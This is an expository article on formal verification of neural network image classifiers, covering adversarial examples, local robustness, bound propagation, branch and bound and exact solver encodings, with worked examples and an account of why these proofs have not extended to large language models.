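# Formal verification of vision classifiers and why it has not carried over to large language models

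## What it means to verify an image classifier

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets a stated requirement on every input the requirement covers. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces the practice to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right number. A neural network is also a program, although it gets its numerical parameters from automatic training and has no hand-written rules. Since about 2017, researchers have proved that neural networks, mainly image classifiers, meet such requirements. They most often prove that small changes to an image do not change the label the classifier assigns. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) write in *BEAVER* that the field generally considers comparable proofs infeasible for large language models, the networks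 behind chatbots, because of their size.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (three for a colour picture), usually on a scale from 0 to 1. It returns one score for each possible class, such as "cat" or "stop sign", and the class with the highest score is the label. The classifier is a deterministic function f from lists of n numbers to lists of k scores, so the same picture always gets the same scores.

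Nobody can prove such a function correct in the full sense that Turing's routine was correct. As Albarghouthi points out, there is no mathematical definition of what makes an array of pixels a picture of a cat, and if there were, there would be little reason to train a network. Verification therefore checks something narrower, called a *property*, which is a precise statement of which outputs a network may give for which inputs.

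The property that dominates the field goes back to an experiment by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choosing. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used an optimisation routine that approximates it. The routine succeeded on every sample they tried, for every network they studied. One of these was AlexNet, a classifier for the ImageNet collection of photographs, which labelled all their altered photographs "ostrich". A person can hardly see the changes, which had an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 scale, or less than two steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

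Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe *adversarial examples* as inputs with small but deliberately worst-case perturbations. For one small network that classifies handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 caused errors on every picture, while random noise of size 0.1 caused none. The adversarial inputs lie in small "pockets" around each picture, and random sampling hardly ever hits them. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, still call the problem unresolved, and theoretical work on it continues, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

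### Local robustness

To rule out adversarial examples near a given picture x, one first has to fix what "near" means. The *perturbation set* is the set of changed pictures that the proof must cover, usually all pictures x′ within some distance ε (epsilon) of x. A classifier has *local robustness* at x if it gives every picture in that set the same label as x. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, write this as a condition on the scores, where c is the label of x:

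f(x′)_c − f(x′)_j > 0, for every other class j and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The *margin* of class c is its score minus the highest score of any other class. The label holds while the margin is positive, so verifying a whole region of pictures depends on the smallest margin anywhere in the region. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) states robustness verification as this minimisation problem. For example, a picture of a cat that scores 6.1 for "cat", 4.0 for "dog" and lower for everything else has a margin of 2.1. If a proof shows that the margin is at least 0.3 for every picture in the region, the classifier labels them all "cat". If the best available calculation shows only that the margin is at least −0.2, the result is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be positive.

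Two distances are in common use. The ℓ∞ distance ("ell-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. A typical choice is ε = 8/255, which lets every value in the picture move independently up or down by as much as 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Each value then has up to 17 possible settings. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the set can hold up to 17 to the power 3,072 pictures, a number with 3,780 digits. That counts only the pictures an ordinary image file can store. Verifiers treat brightness as continuous, so the set they cover is infinite.

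The ℓ2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Within a given ℓ2 distance, an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8.

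A proof for one distance does not generally carry over to the other. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows a single value to change by half the brightness range, which an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255 forbids. Changing all 3,072 values of the small picture by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit, but the change has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 limit. Both distances are also rather crude measures of whether two pictures look the same to a person. Geng and colleagues ask whether a picture and a crop of it should count as similar. Most people would say yes, but a crop can change a large share of the pixels by a lot and so fall far outside either set.

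### What a verifier may claim

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a given network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) defines a verification task as a network, a property and a time limit. A typical task has one digit classifier, one picture and one ε. The verifier searches for a counterexample, a picture in the perturbation set that the network labels differently. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time or precision and return "unknown".

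A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier can return "unknown" even when the network is robust around an image, as with the −0.2 bound above. This is inconvenient, but an unsound verifier is useless because its proofs can't be trusted. The competition's scoring reflects this difference by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducting 150 for a wrong answer.

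Guarantees also differ in how certain they are. A *deterministic guarantee* has no chance of error from sampling. A *statistical guarantee* is based on random samples and holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. Li and colleagues describe a deterministic method as one that never certifies a picture with an adversarial example within the set, and a probabilistic method as one that does so with a small probability fixed in advance.

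*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) uses probability differently, as part of the property itself. Its "probabilistic local robustness" is the probability that a randomly chosen picture from the perturbation set keeps the label. A network could score 99.9999% on this measure and still have adversarial examples around the original picture, because the pockets that Szegedy and colleagues found take up so little room. The measure suits random disturbances, such as a scratched camera lens, much better than it suits an opponent who is looking for those pockets.

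### Testing, attacks and randomized smoothing

Testing runs the network on particular inputs and checks the answers. Even a billion tests would cover only a tiny fraction of one picture's perturbation set, whose size is a 3,780-digit number. An adversarial attack is a more targeted test that uses the network's own parameters to search for a picture it mislabels. If the attack succeeds, that picture is a counterexample, which settles the question. Cohen and colleagues note that a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had withstood the known ones.

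Attacks and proofs complement each other, and Li and colleagues describe them as bounding the same quantity from opposite sides. Suppose a network labels all of 100 test pictures correctly, an attack breaks 30 and a verifier proves 45 robust. The number of robust pictures then lies between 45 and 70, and 25 remain undecided. The network's *certified accuracy* is 45%, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at the stated ε.

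Randomized smoothing takes samples, as testing does, but adds a theorem that carries the result from the samples to every picture in a region. Cohen and colleagues start from any classifier f and build a new one, g. To label a picture, g considers copies of it with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every value, and returns the label that f gives most often. Suppose f gives the top label with probability at least p_A and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then g keeps its label for every change with an ℓ2 size below

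R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations.

This works because moving the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, and after a small move the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues work out which classifier would lose the top label fastest under such a move. With two classes, that classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and even it keeps the top label in the majority up to distance R. If σ = 0.25 and p_B = 1 − p_A, a radius of 0.5 requires about 97.7% of the noisy copies to get the top label.

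The theorem is certain, but the guarantee is statistical because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. On ImageNet they reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, using a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a distance of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds. The method uses only f's predictions, so f can be any size. But the guarantee applies to g, and the original network f remains as fragile as before.

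### What a robustness proof leaves out

A proof of local robustness covers one picture and one perturbation set. Geng and colleagues tested whether many such proofs together give a guarantee for pictures in general, using MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Verified ℓ∞ neighbourhoods of the training pictures covered 0% of the test pictures. Test pictures lie further from the nearest training picture than adversarial examples do, so any neighbourhood small enough to exclude adversarial examples is too small to include the test pictures. One can run a verifier on each new picture as it arrives, but this shows only that the label is stable, not whether it is correct.

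Stability and correctness are separate properties. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" is robust everywhere. Certified accuracy guards against this by counting only correctly classified pictures, but it relies on the dataset's labels, some of which are wrong. For example, Geng and colleagues show an MNIST test digit labeled 7 that their analysis of the network assigns to 1.

Some networks can be verified against richer properties. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is an aircraft collision-avoidance controller that takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and returns one of five instructions. Cordeiro and colleagues report that its engineers could require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This rule covers a whole class of real situations because each input has a physical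 meaning. An image classifier's inputs are pixel values, and the brightness of a particular pixel doesn't help anyone write a rule for stop signs.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that analysis of the AI component alone can overlook risks from its interaction with the rest of the system. For example, a car with a provably robust sign classifier may still run a stop sign if its camera is pointing elsewhere. There is also a gap between the network in the proof and the network on the chip because, as Ladner and colleagues explain, many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while computers round.

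### How a language model differs

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Typical pieces are "ing" and "pre" (Phuong and Hutter, 2022, *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*). The network turns each token into an *embedding*, a vector of numbers that represents it. The network's layers transform these vectors, and the last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. This computation is called a *forward pass*. A separate step then picks a token according to the probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a complete response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09.

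A language model's forward pass is as deterministic as an image classifier's. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that the generated text usually is not deterministic, because tokens are chosen randomly. A proof about an image classifier has to cover every input in a region, but each input has exactly one output. A language model has a distribution of outputs even for a single fixed prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible sequences of 100 tokens.

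The contrast disappears if the model always takes the most likely token, because each prompt then has one response. It also disappears if the model only has to label a review as positive or negative. The model is then a classifier, and Levy and colleagues apply the definition of local robustness to it directly. For ordinary sampled text, though, the contrast remains. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the sampling step cuts off the unlikely tokens, every possible response has some chance of appearing, so the model cannot satisfy a property that says certain responses never appear. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore define the verification problem for a language model as computing the total probability, for a given prompt, of the responses that satisfy the property.

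## How a verifier proves robustness

To prove local robustness, a verifier must show that the margin is positive at every point of the perturbation set. The margin is a formula made of additions, multiplications and one simple non-linear function applied many times. A program can calculate bounds on its value over the whole set without trying individual inputs. The main methods differ in how much of the formula they keep exact and in how much computation that takes.

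A network with two neurons is enough to show how they work. A *neuron* multiplies each number it receives by a fixed weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a non-linear function. A very common choice for this function is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and each may take any value between −1 and 1. The perturbation set is therefore everything within an ℓ∞ distance of 1 from the point (0, 0). The network computes

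z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₁ = ReLU(z₁),

z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = ReLU(z₂),

margin = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂.

The margin is positive everywhere. Its smallest value is 0.5, for example at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0. This function has only two inputs, so we can confirm this by plotting it. We can't plot a classifier with 3,072 inputs and thousands of neurons, so a verifier has to show by calculation that the margin is positive.

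### Intervals

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, replaces every number in the network with a range. The sum x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 + 1 and at least −1 − 1, so z₁ lies between −2 and 2, as does z₂. After the ReLU, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2, so the margin is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This lower bound is sound, but it doesn't prove robustness because it is negative.

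A margin of −1.5 would require h₁ and h₂ to be 2 at the same time, which is impossible because h₁ is 2 only when x₂ = 1 and h₂ is 2 only when x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic tracks the range of each neuron but not their shared dependence on x₂, so in effect it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. This happens even without the ReLUs. The sum z₁ + z₂ equals 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but adding the ranges of z₁ and z₂ gives −4 to 4.

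The ranges are exact in the first layer of a network because the inputs can vary independently. They lose precision when a later neuron combines values that share inputs, and the loss compounds with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured this in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, where spreading a verifier over two graphics processors (GPUs) forced them to use intervals for some of the intermediate limits. They compared the results with those of a tighter method on three digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer. The limits agreed almost perfectly with two layers and were off by as much as 5.6 with four. With six layers they were off by as much as 792, which makes them useless for any ordinary margin.

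### Linear bounds

A tighter method has to keep track of where each value came from. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) does this with a method called CROWN, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) uses a very similar one called DeepPoly. Both are *bound propagation* methods, which compute, layer by layer, limits that the network's values can't leave for any input in the perturbation set. Interval arithmetic is the simplest such method. DeepPoly stores more for each neuron: a lower and an upper number, and also a lower and an upper linear formula in terms of the neurons before it (*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, 2025).

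Weighted sums are already linear, so the only difficulty is the ReLU. If its input z can't be negative anywhere in the perturbation set, the ReLU returns z unchanged. If z can't be positive, it returns zero. Both are linear, and the verifier loses nothing. The trouble comes from an *unstable neuron*, a ReLU whose input can have either sign within the set. Here the verifier uses a *relaxation*: it replaces the exact function with a simpler region that contains it. Suppose z has a lower limit l below zero and an upper limit u above zero. The graph of the ReLU runs flat from l to 0 and then rises to the height u. It never goes above the straight line that joins its two ends, so

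h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

It also never goes below a line through the origin whose slope α is between 0 and 1, so

h ≥ αz.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, and the upper line becomes h ≤ (z + 2)/2. This is exact at both ends and too high by 1 in the middle, at z = 0. Putting in the formulas for z₁ and z₂ gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2.

The two x₂ terms cancel, which interval bounds miss because they don't track that both terms depend on x₂. The margin is at least 2.5 − (x₁ + 2) = 0.5 − x₁, and since x₁ is at most 1, it is at least −0.5. This bound is tighter than −1.5 but still negative, so a verifier that stopped here would return "unknown".

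In a deeper network the same calculation runs backwards from the margin to the inputs. The verifier writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. It then replaces each neuron with one of its two lines, the lower line if the neuron's weight is positive and the upper line if it is negative, because both choices push the total down. Next it writes each z as a weighted sum of the layer before and repeats the step. When only the inputs remain, the result has the form

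margin ≥ A·x + b,

where A is a list of weights, one per input value. Such a formula is easy to minimise over a perturbation set of size ε around a picture x₀. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the general solution, which for an ℓ∞ set is

A·x₀ + b − ε · (the sum of the absolute values in A).

For an ℓ2 set, the Euclidean length of A replaces the sum. In the example, A is (−1, 0), b is 0.5 and ε is 1, so the result is again −0.5.

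The lines for an unstable neuron depend on l and u, which the verifier finds by running the same backward calculation from that neuron. It must therefore work through the network from front to back and start a new backward pass at every layer. This takes more computation than backpropagation, the backward calculation used to train networks. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) points out that backpropagation usually starts only from the small last layer, while a verifier also has to start from intermediate layers with orders of magnitude more neurons. The method is still fast compared with exact methods. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues needed about a minute on one processor core to bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

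The upper line is effectively fixed, but the slope α of the lower line can vary. Zhang and colleagues choose it separately for each neuron to keep the gap to the true ReLU small. The gap has the smallest area with α = 1 when u is larger than −l, and with α = 0 when u is smaller. This increased the distance they could certify by up to 26% over Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives both lines the same slope. However, *Fastened CROWN* (2019) reports that tighter lines at each neuron sometimes lead to a looser final limit. α-CROWN, a later version of Zhang and colleagues' method, therefore adjusts all the slopes together by gradient ascent, taking many small steps in whichever direction raises the final limit. Any slopes between 0 and 1 are valid, so the verifier can stop at any point and still have a sound result. Adjusting the lower slopes doesn't help in the two-neuron example, because h₁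 and h₂ have negative weights and only the upper lines matter.

### Splitting into cases

To get from a bound of −0.5 to a proof, the verifier can remove the relaxation where it loosens the bound most. *Branch and bound* splits a problem into cases and bounds each one, splitting further until all are decided. For a ReLU network, the natural split is on the sign of one unstable neuron's input. That neuron is linear in each half, so it no longer needs a relaxation.

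Suppose the verifier splits on z₁. Where z₁ is negative, h₁ is 0 and the upper line for h₂ is enough to show a margin of at least 0.5, so this half needs no further splitting. Where z₁ is zero or more, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, but h₂ is still relaxed, so the verifier can show only that the margin is at least 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is −0.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The verifier therefore splits this half again, on z₂, and ends up with three cases.

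| Case | h₁ | h₂ | The margin is at least | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ < 0 | 0 | at most (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 | 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 | 0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |

Every allowed input falls into one of these cases, so the margin is positive everywhere and the proof is complete.

The method always reaches an answer if it has enough time. Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every unstable neuron, the network is linear within that case. Linear programming, which minimises a linear formula under linear conditions, then finds the exact minimum. If the minimum is negative, the point where it occurs is a counterexample.

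The number of cases can double with each unstable neuron, because each one can be on or off whatever the others do. Ten unstable neurons give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10^90. The worked example needed only three of a possible four because the relaxation was good enough to settle one half without splitting it further. Verifiers rely on this happening on a large scale. No known method can guarantee it, since the problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

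The order of the splits also greatly affects how many cases the verifier must check. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared two rules for choosing the next neuron on networks that classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One rule uses a quick estimate of how much each split would raise the limit. The other takes the few most promising neurons and computes the limits that would result from splitting each one. On one network, the second rule cut the average number of cases from 205 to 41.

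### Exact encodings

Another approach is to write the whole question as equations and inequalities and give them to a solver. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checks for a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies all of the network's equations and breaks the property.

All these conditions except the ReLUs are linear, so the simplex algorithm, a classic method of linear programming, can handle them. It starts with some value for every variable and repeatedly adjusts variables that lie outside their permitted range. A general-purpose logic solver would split each ReLU into two cases and could end up trying every combination. The main idea of Reluplex, in Albarghouthi's account, is to postpone these splits. Each ReLU gets two variables, z for its input and h for its output, and the solver temporarily lets h differ from the ReLU of z. It repairs this mismatch the same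 way it repairs an out-of-range variable. It splits on the sign of z only after it has had to repair the same pair five times.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes one input x and returns h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(z₁), h₂ = ReLU(z₂), z₁ = x and z₂ = −x. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. The solver starts with every variable at 0 and raises the output to 0.5, then raises h₁ to 0.5 to keep the sum correct. This violates h₁ = ReLU(z₁) because z₁ is still 0, so the solver raises z₁ to 0.5, which forces x to 0.5 and z₂ to −0.5. All the constraints now hold, since h₂ is still 0, the correct output for a negative input. The solver has found that x = 0.5 produces an output of 0.5 without splitting either ReLU into its active and inactive cases.

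Reluplex also tightens the limits on its variables as it runs, and this alone settles the example with two neurons. A counterexample there needs h₁ + h₂ to be at least 2.5. Neither value can exceed 2, so each must be at least 0.5. Both ReLUs must then be on, so h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁. But 2x₁ is at most 2, so no counterexample exists. Branch and bound needed three cases for the same result because it didn't use the assumption that the property fails.

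Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu aircraft controllers, which have 300 ReLUs each. After splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, they often found that the tightened limits fixed all the others. Checking one rule for an intruder directly ahead took 52,080 splits across 42 networks. This averaged 11 minutes and about 1,240 splits per network, a tiny fraction of 2^300. For another rule, the solver failed on four of 45 networks. Reluplex also solved eight simpler problems with a limit of four hours, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them. The commercial solver Gurobi solved three and timed out whenever it had to split. Of four general-purpose logic solvers, two solved two problems each and two solved none. For speed, Reluplex uses ordinary rounded arithmetic. It checks the accumulated error at regular intervals, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness.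 *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, the usual type for images.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use a different exact encoding. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a switch a, which is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

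h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0. These are the two states of the ReLU, so the encoding is exact.

Solvers for such programs also use branch and bound. They begin by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the linear bounds again. In the example, the last two inequalities become h ≤ 2a and h ≤ z + 2 − 2a. Adding them gives 2h ≤ z + 2, which is the earlier upper line. The solver's first result is therefore −0.5 again, and it has to fix the switches one at a time to improve it.

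Much of the verifier's speed comes from tight limits l and u. Tjeng and colleagues compute them with intervals first, and use the slower linear programming only for neurons whose sign the intervals don't determine. On one digit classifier, their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per picture. The average rose to 4,598 seconds when they replaced l and u with a single symmetric limit, as some earlier encodings had done, and to 58 seconds when they computed the limits over all possible pictures instead of the perturbation set. Their verifier found the nearest adversarial example 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

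Their results also show that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Two of their digit classifiers have the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, and differ only in how they were trained. At ε = 0.1, one had 121 unstable neurons on average and took 3.5 seconds per picture, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. A third classifier was ten times as large, with 48,064 ReLUs, but only 312 were unstable, and it took 46 seconds. Verification time depended more on the number of unstable neurons, and on how many wrong labels the verifier could rule out early, than on the total number of ReLUs.

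### How α,β-CROWN combines the methods

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025, uses nearly everything described so far. It addresses a practical problem with branch and bound. Older verifiers ran a linear programming solver on every case. These solvers account for the conditions that define a case, such as z₁ < 0, but they are slow, and it is hard to run many of them in parallel on a GPU. Linear bound propagation is fast and suits a GPU well, but its basic form ignores those conditions.

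Wang and colleagues solved this with extra adjustable numbers, which they call β. Suppose the verifier is working on the case z₁ < 0 and some later neuron receives the sum 1 − x₁ − x₂. Over all allowed inputs, this sum ranges from −1 to 3, but in this case x₁ + x₂ is negative, so the sum is always above 1 and the neuron is stable. Basic bound propagation uses only the ranges of x₁ and x₂, so it still gives a lower limit of −1 and treats the neuron as unstable. The new method adds β(x₁ + x₂) to the sum, where β is zero or positive. The added term is never positive in this case, so any lower limit on the new sum also holds for the original. With β = 1 the new sum is 1, and the limit rises from −1 to 1.

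As with the slopes α, every permitted value of β gives a sound limit, and the verifier searches for good values by gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues proved that with the best α and β, the method matches the result of a linear programming solver that uses the same limits l and u. It can also find a tighter limit than the solver, because it can improve l and u at the same time. If the sign conditions contradict each other, no input remains and the limit grows without end as β grows, so the verifier can discard the case. Combined with branch and bound, the method is sound and complete.

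Each case now needs only matrix multiplications, so a GPU can process thousands of cases at once. On 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network, an older verifier based on linear programming averaged 1,021 cases in 2,368 seconds and ran out of time on 36% of the properties. The version by Wang and colleagues averaged 208,018 cases in 118 seconds and ran out of time on 3%. That is about 4,000 times as many cases per second. The older verifier's figures come from its own developers, though, so different hardware probably accounts for part of the gap.

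The complete tool's developers describe further parts of it in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). For smaller networks, it can switch to the mixed-integer encoding, with limits from α-CROWN. It also uses *cutting planes*, which are extra inequalities that rule out part of the relaxed problem without ruling out any real solution that still matters. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that the tool's BICCOS component derives such inequalities from the cases that branch and bound has already worked through.

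The two-neuron example shows why this can help. Suppose the verifier has proved the case in which both ReLUs are on. Any remaining counterexample must then have at least one of them off, so the switches satisfy a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. The relaxed encoding contains h₁ ≤ 2a₁ and h₂ ≤ 2a₂. Together these give h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 in all remaining cases, and the verifier doesn't need to check them separately. In a large network, one such inequality can shorten the work in many branches. The 2025 version of the tool added another way to discard parts of a case early, which cut the running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

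Memory often limits the tool on large networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that in branch and bound, the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights. Each neuron needs its own l and u, and calculating each of these uses a separate set of slopes for all the earlier unstable neurons. The number of slopes therefore grows with the square of the number of neurons unless neurons share them. Wang and colleagues let all neurons in a layer share one set, which saves memory but makes the bounds somewhat looser.

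### The convex relaxation barrier

Splitting would be unnecessary if a better relaxation could close the gap by itself. For a single ReLU, the best possible relaxation on a graph of h against z is the triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This is the smallest *convex* region (one without dents) that contains the whole function. CROWN and DeepPoly are somewhat looser because they use only one lower line at a time and never solve the full problem exactly, so it was natural to hope that an exact solution with the triangles would be much better.

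Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this hope in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They showed that a large class of existing methods, including CROWN and DeepPoly, approximate the same problem, in which each ReLU has its own convex region. The optimum of that problem limits every method in the class. They also proved that the same limit applies to methods based on the dual, a standard way of turning a minimisation problem into a maximisation problem. To compute the optimum, they solved two linear programs for every neuron in the network to get the tightest l and u, then solved the final linear programs for the margin. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processors and took more than 22 years of processor time.

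They compared the results on the *robust error*, the share of test pictures that the network misclassifies or that have an adversarial example. Counterexamples give a lower limit on this share, and proofs give an upper limit. The table shows four of their results, all for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. "Adversarial" training means training on adversarial examples.

| Training | ε | Robust error is at least | At most, by mixed-integer solver | At most, by best single-neuron relaxation | At most, by a fast linear method |
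|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.18% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| For linear bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the top row, the true robust error is between 4.18% and 5.78%. The best single-neuron relaxation proves only that it is at most 10.04%, so it fails to verify more than 4% of all test pictures even though the network is robust on them. It uses far more computation than the fast method, but improves the bound by just over 3 percentage points. In the second and third rows, the mixed-integer solver hit its one-hour limit on many pictures, so the true values are uncertain. Still, at least 27% of the test pictures in the second row are robust but cannot be verified by any single-neuron relaxation. The gap between the bound and the true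 error nearly disappears in the last row, where the network was trained to make linear bounds work well.

Salman and colleagues also found that, for digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, attacks found adversarial examples only at 1.5 to 5 times the distance that the relaxation could certify. This comparison covers just ten pictures per dataset, and part of the gap may exist because the attacks missed closer examples. Tjeng and colleagues had avoided this uncertainty for some small networks by computing the exact distances. Under the ℓ∞ measure, the best certified distance from the fast methods was less than half the true one. The two-neuron network has a similar gap. Its label holds for all inputs up to a distance of 1.25 from the centre, but linear bounds can prove this only up to 0.83 and intervals only up to 0.625.

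The same network shows where the barrier comes from. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, z₁, z₂, h₁ and h₂ all equal 1. The triangles allow h₁ and h₂ to be as high as 1.5, and neither triangle prevents both from reaching that value at once. When they do, the margin is −0.5, so further optimisation with these triangles cannot improve on the result of the linear bounds.

One way past this barrier is to add an inequality that involves more than one neuron. Here h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 holds for every allowed input, and adding it to the triangles raises the limit to 0.5. Multi-neuron methods such as kPoly and PRIMA search for such inequalities. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) instead bounds each neuron individually, using the separate inputs to its sum as well as the total z. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding these gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, and so again a margin of at least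 0.5. Semidefinite programming, a more powerful but much slower kind of optimisation, can also take account of how neurons in a layer interact. Splitting gets past the barrier more directly, because once the sign of a neuron is fixed, its triangle shrinks to a line.

Wang and colleagues compared most of these methods on the same networks and pictures. On one small convolutional digit classifier, attacks had shown that at most 73.2% of the pictures could be robust. Plain linear bounds verified 15.8%. kPoly verified 34.7%, taking an average of 477 seconds per picture, and PRIMA verified 59.8%, taking 42 seconds. Branch and bound with β verified 72.7% in 7 seconds, within 0.5 percentage points of the upper limit. On another digit classifier, semidefinite programming verified 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per picture, while branch and bound verified 70.5% in 21 seconds. The advantage depends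 a lot on the network. On a larger CIFAR-10 classifier, plain linear bounds already verified 24.1% out of a possible 24.8%, so the more elaborate methods could add less than one percentage point.

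## Networks trained or built to be verifiable

When a verifier fails on an ordinary classifier, it is usually because the network isn't robust. The standard remedy is adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples. This makes the network much harder to fool and robust around many pictures, but the verifier's bounds then tend to be too loose to prove that robustness.

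De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tested how often a verifier could prove an adversarially trained network robust. On CIFAR-10, a seven-layer convolutional network trained for ε = 2/255 labelled 88.2% of the test pictures correctly, and still labelled 73.3% correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. A branch-and-bound verifier with up to ten minutes per picture proved 1.2% of the first 500 pictures robust. For ε = 8/255, the network labelled 41.6% correctly under attack, and the verifier proved none of the 500 robust. The verifier did better on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where it proved 17.4% robust at the smaller ε of 1/255.

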